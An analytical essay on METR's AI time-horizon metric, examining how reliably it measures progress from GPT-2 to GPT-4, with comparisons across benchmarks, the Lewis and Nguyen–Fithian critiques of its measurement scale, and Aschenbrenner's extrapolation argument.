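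Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take a person 1 minute and the other half take 10 minutes. With that slope, a score of 50% gives a horizon of about 3 minutes, 70% gives about 11 minutes, and 90% gives about an hour, six times as long as the longest task. So the method is reasonable in the middle of a benchmark's range and unreliable near the top, where a few points of score change the horizon severalfold. On its own suite, METR found that horizons computed from overall scores were always within a factor of two of the original ones and usually within 25%.

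The human times are rougher than those in METR's suite. For MATH, a set of contest problems, Thomas Kwa built an app and timed himself. For AIME, a school contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes, he assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For OSWorld, which tests computer use through screenshots, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations, increased by 38% because people complete only 72% of the tasks.

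| Field | Benchmarks | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics, science | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, AIME, GPQA | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving | Tesla's driver-assistance software | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful horizon | – |

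METR's suite is in the middle of the first group, so its doubling time isn't peculiar to its own tasks. Horizons vary much more than doubling times do. If the computer-use gap had been as wide in 2023, GPT-4's horizon on computer-use tasks would have been 2 to 6 seconds, about the same as GPT-2's horizon on software tasks.

Part of that gap comes from models' trouble using a mouse. OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, and Kwa and colleagues note that none of METR's tasks require a mouse. But clicking can't explain the whole gap, because models did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read web pages as text.

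Time horizons also grow at different rates in different fields. A horizon that doubled every 20 months would grow five- or sixfold in the 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, instead of 120-fold. METR warns that its sample may lean towards fast-moving fields, since people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

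The study provides little evidence about the models before GPT-4, because few of these benchmarks have scores for them. LiveCodeBench's scores, for example, begin with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024.

### Video questions, where length hardly matters

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models.

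Video length only weakly predicts difficulty on Video-MME, a set of questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of the questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Taking 1 minute and 45 minutes as typical lengths, the odds of failure rose by only about 15% each time video length doubled. METR extrapolates that the model's score would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but this does not mean that Gemini 1.5 Pro could do 16 hours of human work.

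One possible explanation is that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. METR tested this by running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, whose creators marked the footage needed to answer each question. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, with an interval that includes zero.

METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take more steps. A person can also skip to the relevant part, so a video's length isn't a good guide to how long a person needs. Similarly, on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no significant relationship to what a job paid.

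Human time predicts difficulty for AI far better on METR's own tasks overall than on the video tasks. But GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes falls between 2 and 30 minutes, the one range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts little about difficulty for AI. GPT-4's figure therefore has a milder version of the video problem.

### How short times for easy tasks steepen a trend

Kwa and colleagues suspect that horizons doubled faster on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's own tasks because the time guesses for the easiest bugs were too low. The error would have to be large to explain the whole difference. In a year, a doubling time of 70 days on SWE-bench Verified gives 5.2 doublings, and one of 104 days on METR's tasks gives 3.5. The extra 1.7 doublings multiply the horizon by about 3.3. The recorded times would therefore have to be about 3.3 times too short for the bugs that set the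 weakest model's horizon, if they were correct for those that set the strongest model's horizon a year later.

An error that large is plausible because OpenAI asked annotators how long a bug would take an engineer who already knew the code. Newcomers must first learn the code, which takes about as long for a small fix as for a large one. In METR's comparison of maintainers with contractors, this made a 5-minute job 16 times as long but a 20-minute job less than 6 times as long. Leaving out the learning time therefore shortens the estimates for easy tasks proportionally more than those for hard ones.

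### Offensive security

A few researchers have repeated METR's method on their own tasks, testing models as old as GPT-2. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied it to the skills used to break into computer systems. Peters, a software engineer who paid for the project himself, combined five sets of tasks, with 552 tasks in total. He wrote 200 of them, which take an expert 1 to 30 seconds. Another 162 involve turning a written request into a command. The remaining 190 are puzzles from security contests, and the first team to solve the longest one took 25 hours.

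His design has an advantage over METR's because the request-to-command tasks take from 4 seconds to 4 minutes, with no gap around one minute like the one between SWAA and HCAST. He tested GPT-2, the same GPT-3 substitute as METR, and a version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 would have benefited most from this design, but it was no longer available to him.

Peters found that horizons doubled roughly every 5 months and that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of what METR had reported for software. He thinks much of that difference could come from the people he compared the models against. For the hardest contest puzzles, he used the time of the first team to submit a solution, and such teams are probably much faster than METR's contractors. Security work may also be harder for models, because one wrong step can ruin a long sequence without any sign of what went wrong.

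His trend implies a horizon for GPT-2 of about 0.03 seconds if horizons double every 5 months, or 0.16 seconds if they double every 6 months. These figures come from extending the trend back from 6 minutes in June 2025 to November 2019, when OpenAI released the largest GPT-2. Both are shorter than any of his tasks, so they are artefacts of extending the curve, but they suggest that GPT-2 failed most of even the shortest tasks.

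The human times are the weakest part of the study. Peters timed himself on some of the short tasks, estimated the others, and relied heavily on an AI model for many of the longer ones. Each model had a single attempt at each task, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, did slightly better than the larger o3, which he attributes to noise. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters announced a follow-up with Jack Payne that would use three to five attempts per task and pay a security professional for time estimates.

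A larger 2026 study by the firm Lyptus Research, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, found a very different horizon for GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-2's horizon was 30 seconds and the best models of early 2026 reached about 3 hours.

| | METR, software (TH1) | Peters, security | Lyptus Research, security |
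|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | under 0.2 seconds, implied by the trend | 30 seconds |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 7 months | 5 months | 9.8 months |
| Growth in 49 months at that rate | about 130-fold | about 900-fold | 32-fold |

The two security studies' estimates of GPT-2's horizon differ by a factor of more than a hundred, far more than their estimates for any recent model plausibly could. Some of the gap may be due to GPT-2's distance from Peters's fitted line. But a horizon near the bottom of a task suite also depends on how the shortest tasks are written and timed, and the two groups wrote and timed theirs separately.

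The 32-fold figure is probably too high for the years before GPT-4. The Decoder gives a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, so growth before then must have been slower than the 9.8-month average. If horizons reached 3 hours in February 2026 and had doubled every 5.7 months since the start of 2024, they would have been about 9 minutes at the start of 2024. Growing from 30 seconds in February 2019 to 9 minutes by then takes one doubling every 14 months. At that rate, horizons would have grown about 10-fold, to around 5 minutes, by GPT-4's release in March 2023.

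The Lyptus trend gives a figure close to METR's for GPT-4 but 15 times METR's for GPT-2. The agreement on GPT-4 may be a coincidence, since the Lyptus figure comes from a trend line and not from GPT-4's own results. Still, the comparison shows that the size of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 can change by a factor of ten while the GPT-4 figure barely changes.

Lyptus also tested GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI programming model, with a higher limit on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). When the limit rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A horizon therefore also depends on how much computation the tester allows.

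### Project Euler

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) takes its human times from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve with short programs. The site already records how soon after publication each user submits a correct answer. The study covers 50 problems and 3,840 attempts by 26 combinations of model and settings.

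Project Euler starts the clock when a problem appears, so a quick solver who started late may have a slow time. Holmes and Schmitt therefore took the geometric mean of the five fastest times for each problem. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates the time most strong solvers would need.

Measured against those five, the strongest models in April 2026 had horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours. The best horizon doubled about every 75 days, compared with METR's 89 days for models since 2024. The rates are similar even though METR timed paid contractors and the other study timed the fastest members of a worldwide community. This fits the earlier point that a bias common to all tasks does not affect the doubling time.

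The study includes no model from GPT-4's generation, so it can't check the early part of the trend. It does test how closely human time tracks the effort a model needs. For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, a problem that takes people ten times as long takes only about 4.4 times as many tokens per correct answer. Among problems the model solves at least half the time, human time accounts for roughly half of the variation in token use per correct answer (on a logarithmic scale). Two problems that take people equally long can therefore differ a good deal in difficulty for a model, even within one narrow kind of mathematics.

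### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues listed five ways their tasks differ from real work on the same subject. A program scores every task, which rules out much work that depends on judgement. No task involves working with or against others. Few tasks require using a limited resource sparingly, and few punish a single mistake. The environment usually doesn't change until the model acts.

To measure how messiness affects success, the researchers scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes. They then compared each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length alone. Each additional factor lowered success by about 8 percentage points. The analysis used models from 2023 and 2024.

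An 8-point drop would lower GPT-4's success rate on a 4-minute task from 50% to 42%. With GPT-4's slope of 0.74, METR's formula then gives a horizon of about 2.6 minutes instead of 4, and a second factor would reduce it to about 1.6. This assumes that the average drop applies to GPT-4 on short tasks, which METR did not test separately.

GPT-2's horizon would not fall with it, because the SWAA questions were not part of the scoring. With GPT-2 still at 2 seconds, GPT-4's horizon would be about 80 times as long with one more factor and 50 times as long with two. Choosing a file in the middle of a real project is also messier than choosing one from a list of four, but nobody has measured by how much.

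Performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues saw no plateau on the messier half. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He argues that METR should have made this its headline result, since METR itself considers those tasks more like real work.

He is right that the headline horizons are too long for realistic work, but a 30% average score isn't comparable with a 50% horizon. The tasks take people from a minute to many hours, so a model with a one-hour horizon could score 30% simply because most of them take longer than an hour. A horizon fitted only to the messy tasks would be a fairer headline figure.

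METR had conceded much of this before Witkin wrote. Kwa and colleagues said the differences cast doubt on whether the trend would carry over to real tasks, and that if it did not, forecasters would need more realistic benchmarks. In July 2025, METR said it expected nearly all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field. It did not know whether the gap is a constant factor, which would leave the doubling time unchanged, or whether the rate of progress differs.

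The measured growth rate may be too high, at least for recent models. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may explain the faster growth since 2024. If so, METR's automatically scored tasks would overstate the abilities of models after GPT-4 more than those of GPT-4 itself, and would exaggerate the later steps more than the step from GPT-2.

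Witkin raises a separate problem that does affect GPT-4. About 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He identified 35 of the 46 task families METR used, and found public solutions for 11 of them and public tasks without solutions for another 10. Memorised answers would lengthen GPT-4's horizon. METR wrote GPT-2's questions itself, years after the model came out, so memorisation is much less likely to have helped GPT-2. Any effect of memorisation therefore makes the step between the two models look too large.

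### What "4 minutes" is relative to

According to Nguyen and Fithian, the meaning of GPT-4's 4-minute time horizon depends on METR's suite of software tasks. GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing self-contained software tasks that take a capable contractor, new to the problem, about 4 minutes. The contractor and the model both work through text, a program can check the result, and GPT-4 runs in METR's scaffold. None of the studies above supports applying the figure to other kinds of task.

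GPT-2's 2-second horizon is relative to single questions that METR's own staff answered. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on AI agents that work through long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) say it is contested whether horizons can be compared across generations of models. The two security studies support that description. Each tested GPT-2 and modern models on a common set of tasks, but their estimates of GPT-2's horizon differ by more than a hundredfold.

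## Whether equal multiples of the horizon are equal amounts of progress

A horizon is a length of time, but someone who asks how much AI improved between GPT-2 and GPT-4 wants to know about ability. Even if both horizons were measured perfectly, how large a gain in ability a 120-fold increase represents would depend on how task length and ability are related.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

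Scales differ in the comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may have finished a second ahead of the runner-up, who may have finished a minute ahead of the next person. On an interval scale, equal differences are equal amounts. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples make sense, as when a 20-second task takes twice as long as a 10-second one.

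Seconds form a ratio scale, so GPT-4's horizon really is about 120 times as long as GPT-2's. But nothing follows from this about ability. METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances are equal multiples, and readers who see a steady climb are relying on a hidden premise:

ability = *a* + *b* × log(horizon), with *a* and *b* constant.

If the premise is true, going from 2 seconds to 20 is as much progress as going from 20 seconds to 200.

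One could instead assume that ability is proportional to the horizon itself, which changes which step was bigger. On the corrected chart, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 3 hours. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is 6.9 doublings and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 5.5, so the earlier step is a quarter larger. In minutes, the later step is 44 times as large, since it adds 176 minutes and the earlier one adds 4. Both assumptions put the three models in the same order.

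Claims about the speed of progress depend on a similar assumption. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that progress on the company's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae explains this as doing in one year what used to take two. That is right only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as one lower down. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement.

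### From human time to difficulty for AI

Nguyen and Fithian tested part of the premise in October 2026, using METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's logistic formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data choose the shape of that relationship by fitting

log odds of success = α − β × *f*(log *t*).

Here *t* is the task's human time, α is the AI's ability, and β is a slope that all the AIs share. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI, and its curve is smooth and can bend but never go down. If *f* is a straight line, the formula becomes the shared-slope version that Barry found to predict best, which is the baseline.

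All 26 AIs share the same *f*, which seems to matter. Barry had also tried flexible curves, but they did no better than the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because he fitted a separate curve for each AI.

They also fitted a richer version in which each task has its own difficulty, equal to the value of *f* at the task's human time plus one adjustment shared by the task's family and another for the task alone. This version also allows for the fact that repeated runs of the same task usually agree.

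Nguyen and Fithian tested the curves on tasks not used to fit them. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both new versions had lower average errors than the baseline on all 12 combinations of four error measures and three ways of weighting the tasks. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the new curves comes from pooling the AIs.

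The fitted *f* is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range vary in difficulty, but their length barely predicts it. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch also affects the example of 2, 20 and 200 seconds. If *f* were exactly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and straight everywhere else, the increase from 2 to 20 seconds would lie entirely on the rising part. The increase from 20 to 200 seconds would reach the flat part at 120 seconds and gain nothing after that, so it would cover only about 78% as much difficulty as the first increase.

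### GPT-4 in the flat stretch

GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes is in the flat stretch, as is most of METR's TH1.1 interval for it, so small changes in its success rate can move its horizon a lot. If its success rate were 52% throughout the stretch, its horizon would be near 30 minutes, about 900 times GPT-2's. At 48%, its horizon would be near 2 minutes, about 60 times GPT-2's.

This exaggerates the problem, because the stretch isn't perfectly flat. But some of the new horizons that Nguyen and Fithian plot for AIs in this range fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. They don't list the values.

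They also offer a chart that doesn't use horizons, showing the chance of success on tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against each AI's release date. The lines for 4 minutes and 15 minutes are close together. An AI with a horizon of 15 minutes is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a horizon of 4 minutes, whatever the length of the task.

### The evidence below one minute

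The evidence on whether *f* is straight below one minute depends on the oldest models, because later ones pass nearly all the SWAA questions. If every model passes two questions, the results don't show which is harder.

The 26 AIs probably include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose TH1 results METR still uses in its long-run trend. METR's March 2026 reanalysis covered 20 AIs, the oldest of them GPT-4, and METR had added three more to its chart by May, which leaves three unaccounted for. If the early models are not included, the data contain almost no information about the shape of *f* at the short end.

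Even if they are included, the evidence below one minute comes from only three models and five families of question, so the finding that *f* is nearly straight outside the flat stretch is much better supported above 30 minutes.

Of the 6.9 doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the first 4.9 take the horizon from 2 seconds to 1 minute, where there is the least evidence about *f*. The next takes it to 2 minutes, and the last is in the flat stretch. So for nearly all of the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the assumption that every doubling is the same amount of progress is either untested or doubtful.

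### The ability score behind METR's horizons

A surprising result from Nguyen and Fithian partly supports METR's chart. Their richer version gives each AI an ability score, α. When they shifted and stretched these scores to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two series nearly coincided (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons are closer to these scores than to Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons.

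An R² of 0.996 means the scores account for 99.6% of the variation in METR's figures. If the published horizons have a standard deviation of about three doublings, the typical remaining gap is about a fifth of a doubling, or 14%. That is far smaller than METR's confidence intervals.

The match occurs because METR estimates each AI's horizon from its results on tasks of every length, and the flat stretch is a small part of that range. The overall estimate of ability is therefore right, even though converting it into minutes gives wrong values in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the match would have failed if *f* had been less straight.

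These ability scores have equal intervals in the sense that a gain of a given size multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. Similarly, an extra 100 points in a chess rating improves a player's odds by the same factor against any opponent. At the average slope METR found on its own suite, each doubling of the published horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, so the 6.9 doublings from GPT-2 to GPT-4 multiply them by about 58.

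The scores on the short questions roughly agree with this. GPT-2 got 40% of them right, or odds of 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 58 gives about 39, or a success rate of 97%, and GPT-4 scored 98%. This check is weak because both horizons depend partly on those same scores, and because a single question changes the odds a great deal when the success rate is near 100%.

Nguyen and Fithian say that if *f* is not a straight line, METR's estimate should not be called a time horizon, though it may still be a good measure of ability. GPT-4's "4 minutes" would then indicate how far it is from other models, but not the length of task it completes half the time. People usually read the chart the other way, treating the minutes as well established and the comparison of progress as speculative.

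### Lewis's argument that no axis is good

Gregory Lewis, whose August 2026 essay Nguyen and Fithian cite among the critiques of METR's method, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a good vertical axis. He reasons that claims such as "a big leap", "hitting a wall" and "exponential progress" are about amounts, so they require at least an interval scale.

His next premise is that measuring an ability involves two links, one from the score to the trait the test measures and one from that trait to the ability people care about. When both links are loose, scores can still rank people correctly, but they can't show how much better one person is than another. Whoever scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths, but someone who scores 6 out of 10 isn't 50% better than someone who scores 4. Running speed has an excellent ratio scale and helps footballers, yet a player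 who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

Lewis then argues that every measure of AI corresponds only loosely to ability in at least one way. A benchmark percentage has a floor and a ceiling, and the last few points may be much harder or easier to gain than the first few. Scores based on odds, like Nguyen and Fithian's, can have equal intervals, but they measure how likely a model is to pass the test questions. A model that beats another in a thousand programming contests for each one it loses isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

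This objection applies to the rescued chart, and Nguyen and Fithian don't try to answer it. They list five conditions that a scale like METR's has to meet but test only two, whether human time predicts difficulty and whether it does so evenly along the scale. They assume the other three, that the tasks represent real work, that one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough, and that human time means the same thing from task to task.

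Lewis also found that the logarithm of an AI's horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks it passes, with the horizon doubling for about every 6 percentage points. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, had similarly argued that a model's accuracy on HCAST alone is enough to predict METR's trend.

The early models fit this pattern too. According to the success rates Kwa and colleagues report, GPT-2 passed about 16% of the 170 tasks and GPT-4 about 51%. That is a gain of 35 percentage points over the 7.3 doublings between their TH1 horizons, or about 5 points per doubling.

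A doubling of the horizon is roughly the same as passing another 5% or 6% of METR's tasks. As Lewis acknowledges, the horizon is still more than a relabelling of the score. METR timed people on the tasks separately, and the curve would not fit if human time had nothing to do with difficulty for AI. But what a doubling represents depends on how many tasks METR happened to write at each length.

Lewis thinks the exponential growth in horizons comes more from how long people take on tasks than from how AI improves. Psychologists who study how long people take on test questions find that the times are roughly log-normal and that a difference in ability multiplies the time taken. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, then an AI that steadily masters harder tasks will have an exponentially growing horizon. In that case, the logarithm of the horizon is a better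 measure of ability than the horizon itself.

He also shows that if progress were measured by the horizon itself, a single version update would count as more progress than all earlier progress in computing. On METR's corrected figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, and that gain of 426 minutes is larger than the whole horizon of Opus 4.5.

This objection is decisive against counting minutes but not doublings. Lewis agrees that taking logarithms brings the figures closer to ordinary judgement. His remaining objections to the premise that all doublings are equal are his general point about loose links and a more specific suspicion about how METR joined its tasks.

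### Do the short questions separate models less sharply?

Lewis suspects that HCAST tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than SWAA questions do. An HCAST task is a series of steps, so a small difference in reliability at each step becomes a large difference in the chance of finishing. If he is right, steady progress would look slow while models were working through SWAA and faster once they reached HCAST. A doubling before GPT-4 would then represent more progress than a doubling after it.

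The scores of the early models give his view some support. From GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the horizon doubled 4.2 times and the odds of success on SWAA rose about 28-fold, or 2.2-fold per doubling. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled 3.2 times on TH1 and the odds of success on HCAST rose about 30-fold, or 2.9-fold per doubling.

However, GPT-3.5's score of 1% on HCAST comes from only about eight passes. If the model had passed twice as many, the rise on HCAST would have been about 2.3-fold per doubling, almost the same as on SWAA. The two averages also mix easy and hard tasks. Lewis's suspicion is plausible, but testing it would require more tasks that GPT-3.5 sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

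### Replies to Lewis

The first argument for treating equal multiples as equal progress is the trend itself. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. The method doesn't force this result because, as Nguyen and Fithian note, it doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons. If doubling the horizon took about as long in 2020 as in 2024, perhaps each doubling was about as much progress.

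A straight trend shows that each doubling of the horizon is an equal amount of progress only if progress was steady, which is itself in question. If progress was accelerating and each doubling required more of it than the last, the chart could look just as straight. Comparing the trend with something measured independently, such as the computation used in training, would be a better test. The trend has also been steeper since 2023 than over the long run, and the horizons alone can't show whether progress sped up or each doubling began to require less of it.

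A better reply is that human time matters in its own right. Employers buy labour by the hour, so it is useful to know how long a job a system can take over, whether or not that length measures ability. In METR's January note, Kwa defends the horizon as an intuitive measure of AI compared with humans. Education has a precedent in the Lexile framework, which ties reading test scores to a scale that people can interpret.

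This reply replaces the claim about ability with one about usefulness, which isn't straightforward either. Kwa himself says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an AI with a longer horizon may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take more human work to fix. Lewis adds that while horizons rose from about 1 hour to 5 hours, the effect of AI on programmers' productivity in METR's studies went from about a 20% loss to perhaps a 20% gain.

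Human time is also a much less useful unit at the bottom of the scale. Nobody hires someone for 2 seconds or even 4 minutes, so we can't use the value of labour to judge whether the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was large or small.

Outside software, how long a task takes humans may not even predict whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Barry considers human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty within METR's suite too, and counts this among the biggest sources of uncertainty.

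Another reply is that forecasting the horizon doesn't require it to measure ability in equal steps. Predicting when it will reach a month of work (167 hours) requires only that the trend continue, and Kwa's extrapolation gives 2030. This is a good but limited answer to Lewis.

Moss showed in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that four reasonable growth curves fit the TH1.1 data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Naam argues that the benchmark trend is a poor guide to real work. He says that in OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, the 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

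### The ends of the scale

Equal multiples of the horizon can't be equal amounts of progress across the whole scale. Kwa accepts there is a good argument that a system able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, because its success rate wouldn't fall to half at any task length. No finite number of doublings leads from 12 hours to infinity, so if a finite amount of progress can produce such a system, at some point each doubling must start to require less progress than the one before.

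Suppose each doubling requires 10% less progress than the last. Infinitely many doublings then require 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times as much progress as the first. If the first doubling takes four months and progress is steady, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling requires only 5% less progress than the last, the sum is 20 and the time is 80 months.

Forecasts depend on small differences in this rate, which are very hard to see in the data. Kwa describes a timelines model by the AI Futures group in which changing such a parameter can move the predicted date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

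It is less clear when the bending starts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* expected the horizon's growth to stay exponential until the last few doublings. The post's author replied that METR probably underestimates how fast models are approaching human level, because it requires the same success rate at every task length. People don't meet that standard. METR's contractors had a horizon of about 1.5 hours, so a system that only matched them would have a finite horizon.

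The scale has a similar problem at the bottom. A program that can do nothing has a horizon of zero, and no number of halvings takes GPT-2's 2 seconds down to zero. If every doubling were an equal amount of progress, getting from nothing to GPT-2 would have taken infinite progress. Doublings stop making sense long before zero, because a person needs a large fraction of a second just to read a question and respond. GPT-2's horizon is only about one doubling above METR's quickest tasks, so it is close to where the scale must fail.

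### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI measures progress without human time. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, using the formula

score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the table of results. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in it, with most models missing most of the benchmarks.

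The units of Epoch's scores are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then 150 after changing the convention, so it makes no sense to say that one model scores 10% more than another. Differences between scores are meaningful only if the S-shaped curve is right for every benchmark. Lewis points out that other curves can fit about as well, though he expects the choice to affect small gaps between models more than the overall picture.

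The index's roughly linear rise over time is broadly consistent with the exponential growth of METR's horizons. Lewis notes that the logarithm of the horizon correlates well with the index, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a roughly constant number of index points. This gives some support to measuring progress in doublings, because the index isn't based on human time.

The support isn't fully independent, because both measures assume the same S-shape and depend on tests that people wrote to distinguish the models of the day. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and Lewis calculates that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. He suspects that this helped speed up both measures around 2024. WeirdML, a single benchmark that Epoch used as a check, did not show the same acceleration.

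The index provides no check on the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because its series of record-holding models begins with GPT-4. Extending the series back to 2019 would require easier benchmarks, just as METR's scale required SWAA.

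## How big the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was

The horizon grew about 120-fold in the 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and METR's interval for GPT-4 widens that to a range of roughly 50-fold to 200-fold:

| GPT-4's horizon | Multiple of GPT-2's | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 minutes | 48 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| 4 minutes | 120 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| 6.9 minutes | 207 | 7.7 | 6.4 |

"Six to eight doublings" is a fair summary of the table, but the table fixes GPT-2's time horizon at exactly 2 seconds. Correcting for lucky guesses would put it closer to 1 second and add a doubling to every row. The table also ignores errors in the human times. METR's different timing rules for short and long tasks could have made the multiple up to four times too large, while leaving out failed human attempts made it somewhat too small. Some of these errors offset each other, so 120 is still a reasonable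 middle value, but it is hard to rule out a true multiple of 30 or 400.

The jump also shows up on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics, on which random guessing scores 25%. Lee lists scores of 32.4% for GPT-2 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Corrected for guessing, these become about 10% and 82%, so the odds of answering correctly without guessing rose about 41-fold. On METR's scale, the odds of success on a given software task rose about 58-fold. The two figures could have been much further apart, since tests differ in how sharply they separate models. MMLU can't measure the next jump, because the best models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93% and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

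### The argument that uses the jump

Much of the interest in this jump comes from an argument about the next one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He counted progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency. If a new training method gets the same result from a tenth of the computation, effective compute has risen by a factor of ten even though the developer has bought no more chips. His argument runs roughly as follows:

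1. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 factors of ten. Raw computation accounts for 3.5 to 4 of these and efficiency for 1 to 2.
2. That rise took models from the level of a preschool child to that of a bright high-school student.
3. Another rise of the same size will bring another gain of the same size.
4. Developers will add 3 to 6 more factors of ten, most likely about five, in the four years after GPT-4.

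He concluded that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also expected extra gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing limits on how people use a model, for instance by giving a chatbot tools and time to think.

The school-age comparison is the loosest part, because nobody can check whether the distance from a preschooler to a high-school student equals the distance from a high-school student to a researcher. With METR's scale, which came out nine months after the essay, the gain can be expressed as a number. If "the same gain" means the same multiple of the horizon, the next jump would multiply GPT-4's 4 minutes by 120, giving 8 hours. This assumes that equal multiples are equal progress, which is doubtful for the early part of the scale.

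### How much horizon a factor of ten buys

Raw computation grew by 3.5 to 4 factors of ten while the time horizon doubled 6.9 times, so each tenfold increase in computation came with 1.7 to 2 doublings. The figure for effective compute depends on how fast efficiency improved, which is much harder to measure.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year. Becker works at METR. Their 95% interval is enormous, from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. Adding 49 months of efficiency gains at those rates to the raw computation gives:

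| Efficiency gain | Factors of ten of effective compute | Doublings per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 1 to 2 factors of ten | 4.5 to 6 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| 1.9-fold a year | 4.7 to 5.2 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| 3.5-fold a year | 5.7 to 6.2 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 37-fold a year | 9.9 to 10.4 | 0.7 |

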